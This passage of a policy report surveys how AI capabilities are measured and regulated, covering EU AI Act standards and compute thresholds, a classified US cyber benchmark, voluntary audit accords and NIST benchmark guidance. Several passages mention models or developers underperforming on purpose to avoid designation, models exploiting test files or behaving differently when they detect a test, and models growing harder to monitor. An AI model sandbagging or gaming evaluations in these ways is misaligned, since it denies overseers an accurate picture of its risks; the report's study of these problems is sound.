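The fourth document, prEN 18283, covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. Drafting it means choosing between measures of bias, as New York City did by decree when it adopted the impact ratio. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified for a job, and 25 of 100 in another. A tool that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors in either group, but its impact ratio is 0.5. To raise the ratio to 1, it would have to select unqualified people from the second group or reject qualified people from the first. If the standard listed both error rates and the impact ratio without specifying which to use, each provider could report whichever made its tool look better.

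CEN can adopt an ISO standard in full or refer to it in a European one, which saves duplicate work. But many of the countries that vote on ISO standards are not bound by the Act, so an ISO standard may not fit the Act, as happened with ISO/IEC 42001.

Even when these documents are finished, they may specify how to measure performance without setting a minimum result. A provider would then know how to calculate the accuracy of its exam software but would still have to judge whether the result was "appropriate". That would be an improvement, because buyers could compare products, but a regulator who thought a result too low would still have to argue each case individually.

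### Who sits on the committee

A company that sells software to detect cheating in exams would rather report overall accuracy than the share of flagged students who had cheated. The people who write the standard decide which figure the company has to report, and outsiders cannot easily find out who those people are.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public. It relied on the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling that people must have free access to harmonised standards.

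According to the European Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, the European Commission had already told the group that it could not release the minutes because of data protection and copyright. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission added that it did not know who the experts worked for, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each of them. It also argued that the 2024 ruling does not apply to the drafting stage, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal.

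In response to the charge of domination, the Commission cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. This is weak evidence because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and "independents" could include the consultants whose clients the complainant wants to know about.

There is better evidence that other interests have a voice. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that handled the quality management standard. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps pay for this, and gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. These organisations still report that the length of the process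 and the cost of taking part make it hard to contribute.

The complainant had suggested copying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and so lose much of the expertise. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to disclosing them, because the committee could publish each expert's employer and still let the expert take part in drafting.

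CEN and CENELEC gave their own position in a reply attached to the Commission's. Their internal rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, though the public can comment during the enquiry. They said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, and cited a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Readers cannot learn from any of these who proposed or opposed a particular test.

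The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, doubted that the 2024 ruling had settled the matter. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's case record (2026). But two days later her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) that she had asked the Commission to make sure the standards bodies work more openly, though such requests are not binding.

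### A threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A model belongs in the stricter category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, and the total used to train a model is its training compute. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning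 that it will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

The Commission can also place a model below the line in the stricter category, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model
- the size and quality of the training data
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- the results of benchmarks and other evaluations of its capabilities
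- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it

The Commission can change the compute threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators to it, without reopening the Act. It does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

For a typical language model, an outsider can estimate training compute from two figures:

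training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic again, or four operations. The total is six for each parameter and each token. Two models of sizes that Meta has used for its Llama series fall on opposite sides of the line:

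| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |

Developers can also estimate the computation used in training from their hardware records. Suppose training uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach the threshold in about 29 days.

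### Why the Act uses compute, and where it misleads

Compute has practical advantages over a test of ability. Developers plan compute in advance because it determines most of the cost, so regulators can know about a model before it exists. Two engineers with the same records should calculate nearly the same figure. There are no test questions to leak, and a company cannot train a model specifically to improve its result. Some US states also use compute thresholds.

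The computing threshold also has some validity. Among models built in similar ways, those trained with more compute generally perform better. When legislators chose the figure, only the largest developers could afford to exceed it. The Act's introduction calls compute one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities at the time the law took effect, and anticipates that the threshold will need adjusting.

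The approximation gets worse as methods improve. Suppose developers halve the compute they need for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a model as capable as one that took 10^25 operations would take only 1.25 × 10^24, an eighth of the threshold, so the presumption would no longer apply to it. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more companies train models that exceed the threshold but are well behind the leaders.

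Developers can also make models more capable without a larger training run. They can train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on part of the large model's skill. They can also let a model work longer on each question, which uses compute after training has finished. Both methods weaken the link between training compute and risk, but the threshold still has some use because the strongest models are likely to be above it.

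The quantity being measured must be defined carefully here too, as with the volume of petrol. Many models activate only some of their parameters for each token. A model that has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens performs about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25. Putting all 600 billion parameters into the formula would give 5.4 × 10^25, which is well above it. The first figure is correct because the Act counts operations, but an outsider who knows only the model's total size cannot calculate it.

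It is also unclear which operations count. The Act's introduction includes the main training run and work intended to improve the model before release, such as generating artificial training data and later fine-tuning. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for several smaller ones, someone has to decide how to divide that compute among them. Such choices matter when the total is near the threshold. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 with a 20 per cent margin of error covers a range from 7.2 × 10^24 to 1.08 × 10^25, which includes the threshold. The Act itself has no rule for deciding such a case, although a cautious provider can notify the Commission.

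### Measuring capability instead

The legal test is already based on capability. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets the test. Article 51 also allows a finding based on suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, but there is not yet an agreed tool for measuring capability.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has worked on ways to classify models by what they can do and how wide their range of abilities is. Some researchers in this field rate tasks by how much they demand of a particular ability, such as logical reasoning, and then find the level at which a model's success rate falls to half. A model that solves 90 per cent of the problems at level 2, 50 per cent at level 3 and 10 per cent at level 4 has an ability of 3. The scale does not depend on any one set of questions, so if the questions leak, testers can write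 new ones at the same levels. But this works only if different people rate the same task at about the same level.

Another option is to combine many benchmarks into a single index and set the threshold at the score of a named reference model. That would fit the Act's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. The threshold would move with every new release unless the Commission froze the reference, in which case ordinary models would eventually exceed the threshold, as they do with compute.

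Any capability threshold would also reverse developers' usual incentive to score as high as possible on a benchmark, because a low score would spare them the stricter duties. A tester who put little effort into elicitation would produce a low score without any obvious cheating. Compute is less exposed to this problem, so there is a good case for still using it to determine which models need testing, and then using the test results to determine which duties apply.

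### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluations

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No harmonised standard contains such protocols. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission directs companies to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document completed in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies, academics and civil society.

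Under the Code, evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Suppose a developer gives a model 50 simulated computer networks to break into, and the model breaks into 10.

- The result has internal validity if it reflects the model's ability in the test. It doesn't if a broken tool blocked the model, if the solutions were in its training data, or if 50 networks are too few to support the conclusion.
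- It has external validity if it is a good guide to what the model could do outside the test, for instance against a real company whose staff are watching for intruders.
- It is reproducible if another team with the same materials and settings gets a consistent result.

These criteria are sensible, and the first two cover much of what this field calls construct validity. Under the Code, developers should also elicit as much from the model as a realistic attacker could. A developer that tests a model without the tools an attacker would use may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

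However, the Code does not prescribe particular tests or set a common pass mark. Each company defines its own levels of risk and decides which it will accept. Two companies could both be following the Code even if one held back a model for succeeding on 10 networks out of 50 and the other released a similar model with the same result.

Article 55 lets a company rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Only following the standard would give the company a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof. Unlike a standard, a code of practice does not go through the recognised standards bodies, a public enquiry or the European Commission's review against the legal text. The Commission describes codes and standards as similar practical tools and calls the presumption an added benefit unique to standards, but that benefit could be large for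 a company in a dispute with the regulator.

The Commission may be wise to wait before requesting a standard. Methods for testing these models change within months, while JTC 21 took more than three years to complete a document on quality management, a much better understood subject. A standard written too early could give legal protection to companies that use outdated tests. But while the Commission waits, regulators have no common measurement for comparing companies.

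They also depend on companies for the numbers. An open letter of November 2026 pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories included three non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including compute figures and evaluation results. European car approval had a similar weakness when manufacturers supplied their own road-load values, though at least a technical service ran or witnessed the test.

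The same newsletter reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, how they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. The signatories of the letter want it to use its powers, if necessary, to evaluate models itself, fine their providers and remove models from the market.

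## The United States: a classified cyber benchmark and voluntary audits

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is highly capable if its developer used enough computing power to train it. In June 2026 the US government decided to measure directly how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and it classified both the test and the threshold.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its immediate cause was Mythos, a model that Anthropic had announced in April but withheld from the public because attackers could have used it to find unknown software vulnerabilities. Other developers soon had similar models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

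### What the order says

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA, part of the Defense Department, spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. CISA helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks.

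The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners" chosen jointly with the government. A power company with early access, for example, could find and fix its security weaknesses before attackers get a similar model. The 30 days run only until this limited release, so the public may have to wait longer.

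The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding which models exceed it, or both. Commentators generally assume that the director decides whether each model exceeds the threshold.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The order is also vague about what to measure. Finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it and moving through a company's network unnoticed are different skills, and a model may be much better at one than another. The order doesn't specify whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's Fable 5 as the public version of a Mythos-class model, with safeguards that pass certain cybersecurity questions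 to a different model. A test of the public service might therefore give Fable 5 a low score, but an attacker who got round the safeguards would have something close to Mythos.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge a designation.

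### An unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House would not say what the final version contained or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. On that point, the official said, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

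The next day, officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Those who attended agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also lists Microsoft as a participant.

Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on that meeting, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose developer keeps the underlying files private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the government's review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it.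 Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because later training could change the score.

Whether a model is covered therefore depends on both what it can do and how its developer distributes it. An open model as good at hacking as a covered one would be exempt, even though its developer could not recall it once people had downloaded it. Outsiders can at least test an open model themselves, but only after its release.

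On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not name any participating companies, and Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

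Neither the NSA nor any developer appears to have announced that a model is covered. This is only weak evidence that no model is covered, because the order requires agencies to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A company might therefore not know that the NSA had designated its model.

### How voluntary the programme is

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that developers can decline to join the program but can't decline to be designated. The order attaches no duty to the designation, so its importance depends on what the government does to companies that decline to join.

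Critics point out that in June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw both from use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, and it released the model widely only after the administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice. The centre is a progressive group that opposes the administration on many issues, but OpenAI itself announced that it had limited the release at the government's request.

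The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that a White House official denied that the government approves releases. It also cites a CNBC report that companies' lists of trusted partners now need government approval. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without statutory authority.

The government imposed the June restrictions before the benchmark was due, which shows that it could hold back a model without an agreed measurement. A benchmark could make such decisions less arbitrary if officials had to cite a score before acting. But if the benchmark is secret, the public could not check the score.

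### Whether the test should be secret

There are good reasons to keep the questions in a cyber benchmark secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to answer them, or to fail them if it wanted to avoid designation. If the questions were secret, the developer could still train the model to do badly on hacking tasks in general, but it would be harder to avoid making the model worse at ordinary programming. Some questions may also be dangerous to publish, because a realistic test could contain working attacks or unpatched flaws. A foreign government might even learn from the threshold which capabilities the NSA considers new.

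These reasons don't justify hiding everything. In its face recognition tests, NIST withholds the photographs but publishes the procedure and the error rates. The NSA could similarly describe the types of task, the tools a model receives and the scoring method without releasing any questions.

Details such as the number of attempts allowed per task can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task on any attempt, and the threshold is a score of 50 per cent. With one attempt per task, it scores about 30 per cent and is not covered. If it gets five independent attempts and only one has to succeed, its expected score is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent, and it is covered. The second setting may be more realistic, since an attacker can usually try again, but outsiders cannot find out which one the NSA uses. They also cannot compare the scores with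 what models do in real attacks, which they would need to do to judge the test's construct validity.

The NSA also has an interest in the result. According to a New York Times report cited by Defense One, the agency is using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A lower threshold would bring more new models into the programme that gives the government early access. There is no public evidence that this interest has influenced the threshold, but the public has no way to check.

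The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

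This would let a second group of experts check the test without making it public. But the assessment would be more independent of developers than of the government, because the centers rely on Defense Department contracts and the NSA is part of that department. The centers would be better placed to find technical mistakes than to resist a threshold that the department wanted.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does. Publishing the criteria need not reveal anything about the benchmark. It would help a rural hospital or a small bank see whether it could qualify, and make it harder for officials to favour political allies.

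### The Commerce Department's testing center

The government already had a civilian body for testing advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of NIST and also writes technical guidance on evaluation. NIST had earlier agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

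The same month, the Washington Post reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do this work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order largely settled the dispute in the NSA's favour. The other agencies have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, but the order does not name Commerce officials as advisers on the determination.

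Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that officials then instructed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised the press reports in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). If they are accurate, the government paused its main public source of results on advanced models while it was creating a classified one.

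A pause in publication doesn't show that anyone changed CAISI's findings, but scientists who cannot publish without permission have less protection if a result is politically inconvenient. CAISI's position within the Commerce Department adds to the problem, because the department deals directly with the developers whose models CAISI tests. The department imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the limited release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

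### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

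The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

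The auditors have no deadline, and they may start a month before the standards they are supposed to check exist. Starting early could be useful if they point out gaps while a company is still writing its standards, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging whether the company meets it.

The commitments may not stay voluntary. Washington is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

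### What an auditor could certify

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that other companies also follow. No equivalent rules exist for the safety of advanced AI models, and each company has its own "minimum internal standards" under the accord.

Suppose a company's standard bars the release of any model that completes more than 12 of 40 simulated cyberattacks, and its new model completes 9. An auditor can check that the company tested the right version of the model, recorded every attempt and counted correctly, and that managers would have had to stop the release if the model had completed 13. These checks make it harder to hide a bad result. But the auditor has no agreed basis for certifying that 12 is a safe limit, that the simulations resemble real attacks, or that a score of 9 at this company means the same as a score of 9 at another.

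Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that audits cybersecurity and AI. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm for a narrow review that leaves out the main risks, and customers might mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' work.

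Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would probably gain from rules that favoured established audit firms. Accreditation could also exclude small research groups that know more about how models fail. Desai partly concedes this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each bring skills the other may lack. The criticism of the accord is sound despite Schellman's interest, because the accord prescribes no calculation. New York City prescribed a formula for its hiring audits, and auditors still disagreed about how to apply it.

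Some auditors are trying to combine the two kinds of work. Desai cites a joint service from the accountants' association AICPA and the certification company AIUC. It pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Frequent retesting suits products that change quickly, but it cannot establish what score is good enough.

### A proposal for an evaluation clearinghouse

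Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The old European system for testing cars had the same weakness, because carmakers chose and paid the testing organisations.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would fund the system through fees. This clearinghouse would be separate from the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in the executive order, which coordinates finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The federation would leave the audits to private firms because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

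Assigning auditors would remove much of the pressure to please the client. A company that expected a bad result might still stay out, unless customers, insurers or the law made participation worthwhile. If political influence on agencies is the problem, a new federal body could be subject to it too, particularly if officials could choose a friendly auditor for one company and a hostile one for another. Randomly assigning qualified auditors would reduce that risk.

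The proposal also calls for minimum benchmarks and standards for auditors. These would be easier to write for conflicts of interest and staff qualifications than for technical competence. Accreditation covers specific tests, so the clearinghouse would first have to decide which test its auditors should be able to perform for most of the dangerous capabilities of AI models.

### California and New York

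State law already imposes some duties on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two thresholds and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's and has the same weakness as a proxy for capability. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. Neither law incorporates a particular standard by reference or sets a pass mark. Each developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publishes a summary of its assessments. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its published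 commitments. If a standards body later agreed on a test, a developer would have to explain how it had taken the test into account, but could still choose a different one.

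## Voluntary evaluation guidance and industry benchmarks

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let large AI developers choose their own tests but require them to explain how their safety frameworks take account of standards and industry best practices. Much of what developers can cite is voluntary guidance and benchmarks built by others. A benchmark can spread without government approval as one developer reports a score, competitors report theirs, and customers begin to expect one.

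### Weaknesses in published benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models. Expert reviewers used a shared codebook to record what each benchmark was meant to measure, its task, its scoring method and the claims its creators made from the results. The review found recurring weaknesses in construct validity.

Four of the review's eight recommendations are about making sure a test measures the intended ability. Benchmark creators should define what they want to measure, avoid measuring anything else along with it, choose representative tasks, and justify the test's validity. A mathematics test made up of long word problems, for instance, also measures reading, so a low score does not show that a model is bad at mathematics. Creators should also acknowledge the limits of reused datasets and prepare for contamination, which happens when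 test questions get into a model's training data.

The other two recommendations are to analyse errors and to use statistics when comparing models. If one model scores 82 per cent on 400 questions and another scores 80 per cent, a leaderboard would rank the first higher, even though a simple calculation gives the two-point lead a margin of error of more than five points either side.

A benchmark with a poorly written paper may still measure something useful, but a regulator or customer who wants to rely on it has to check this independently. Doing so is expensive, and few customers are equipped for it.

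### NIST's draft, step by step

In January 2026 CAISI, NIST's center for testing advanced models, published AI 800-2, a draft guide to tests that software can run and mark. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

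The draft follows the order in which a tester would work. For example, a bank might want to know whether a model can answer customers' questions about mortgages.

1. **Define the aim and the construct.** The bank decides whether it wants to compare several models or look for the worst mistakes one model might make. It also defines the ability it wants to measure. "Answers common mortgage questions correctly" is a better definition than "understands finance".
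2. **Choose a benchmark.** A professional finance exam may be a poor choice if customers ask different things. The bank also considers whether the exam questions were in the model's training data.
3. **Fix the protocol.** The bank settles the instructions, the model's settings, the number of attempts and the scoring. The draft's design principles include comparability, realistic conditions, cost control and getting good performance from the model. These can conflict. Identical instructions make the comparison stricter, but they may suit one model better than another.
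4. **Run the test.** The bank keeps records and looks for bugs. A marking program might reject "4.5%" because the answer key has "4.5 per cent".
5. **Analyse and report.** The bank states the uncertainty, which has at least two sources: the model may answer the same question differently next time, and the bank could have picked other questions. It shares details of the test and limits its claims to what it tested.

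NIST covers the statistics at greater length in a companion document, AI 800-3. The bank cannot decide what score is good enough from these steps alone. It would also need to know how much harm a wrong answer does and how often its own staff make mistakes.

### What commenters wanted to add

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft concentrates on how often a model succeeds and neglects how reliably it does so. They drew on more than 500 benchmark runs in which 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked as agents. They ran each task five times.

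An average score can hide large differences in reliability. Two agents could each average 70 per cent on the same 100 tasks, but the first might always succeed at the same 70 and fail at the other 30, while the second has a 70 per cent chance of success at every task. If both attempted every task five times, the first would succeed every time on 70 tasks and the second on about 17 (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). A business could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it could not predict when the second would fail.

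The Princeton group measured this kind of consistency, along with robustness to changed conditions, the ability to predict failure, and the severity of failures. Agents often handled a broken connection well but failed when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

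The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and much stronger models have appeared since. One result also shows how a faulty benchmark can make an agent look unreliable. A customer-service benchmark had wrong answers in its answer key, so agents that were confident and correct appeared overconfident. When the researchers used a checked subset of the tasks, scores for predicting failure improved for almost every agent.

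The group wants NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of a test protocol, whereas the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, and testing reworded versions of each task adds to the cost. That expense is easier to justify for an agent that can issue refunds by itself than for a chatbot whose drafts a person checks.

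The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups raised a second objection in the alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They argue that the most important decisions come in the first step, when testers choose what to measure. The alliance had applied the draft to models that recommend homes to buyers, looking for racial steering, or directing people to different neighbourhoods according to their race. It concluded that a technically sound evaluation could miss discrimination altogether if nobody had made detecting it an objective.

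The groups want tests for discriminatory treatment and outcomes, and new benchmarks for fields such as housing, lending and employment. They also want human checks, because the alliance's staff found invented answers and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed. Some of their requests, such as mandatory monitoring after release, go beyond what a voluntary testing guide can impose. But the criticism of the first step is sound, because even careful statistical analysis cannot reveal a harm that the test doesn't measure.

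The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to consider certification as a use of evaluation results, noting that these results increasingly inform regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting. If insurers begin to price policies by benchmark scores, they could create commercial pressure to follow NIST's voluntary practices, like the pressure that developed around electrical safety tests in the 1890s.

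### International guidance for outside testers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

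*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* builds on NIST's draft and is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. Its most detailed advice concerns elicitation, in which a tester may reword the instructions, let the model reason for longer or change other settings to improve the model's score. But if the tester tries 50 wordings and reports the best score, part of the improvement will be luck with those particular questions.

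The network therefore recommends dividing a benchmark into three sets. The tester explores the model's behaviour on two to five questions, tunes the settings on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, and uses the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. These shares are a rule of thumb. With a 400-question benchmark, the final set might have 100 questions, and a score of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about eight points either side, compared with about four on all 400. The tester accepts a less precise score to avoid an inflated one. Small benchmarks may have too few questions for both useful tuning and a precise score.

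Testers should also record every setting they tried, including those they rejected, and whether the model's safeguards were on. If software marks the answers, people should check a sample. The network warns that models may find the answers online, exploit files left in the test environment, or behave differently when they detect a test, which they may do without mentioning it.

The document leaves out much of the testing that matters most for advanced models:

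- red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards
- tests of agents
- assessments by specialists of whether a model can do professional work
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with an AI model and without it

A multiple-choice test might show that a model can answer many chemistry questions correctly, but an uplift study would be needed to find out whether beginners can do something dangerous with the model that they couldn't do with a search engine. The network started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, and it may cover other kinds of evaluation later. Its guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still not know whether a score was alarming.

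In November 2026 CAISI, under its newer abbreviation CAISSI, released a draft on uplift studies for comment until 22 February. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The same month, the developer Anthropic published its own recommendations on propensity tests in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026).

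### AILuminate and the ISO standards

Guidance on how to test still leaves each evaluator to choose a benchmark. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, offers a chatbot safety benchmark called AILuminate. Its twelve hazard categories include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons capable of mass casualties, self-harm, hate, privacy and defamation. MLCommons publishes some prompts for practice and keeps others hidden for the official test. AI models judge whether each of the chatbot's answers breaks the rules for the relevant hazard category.

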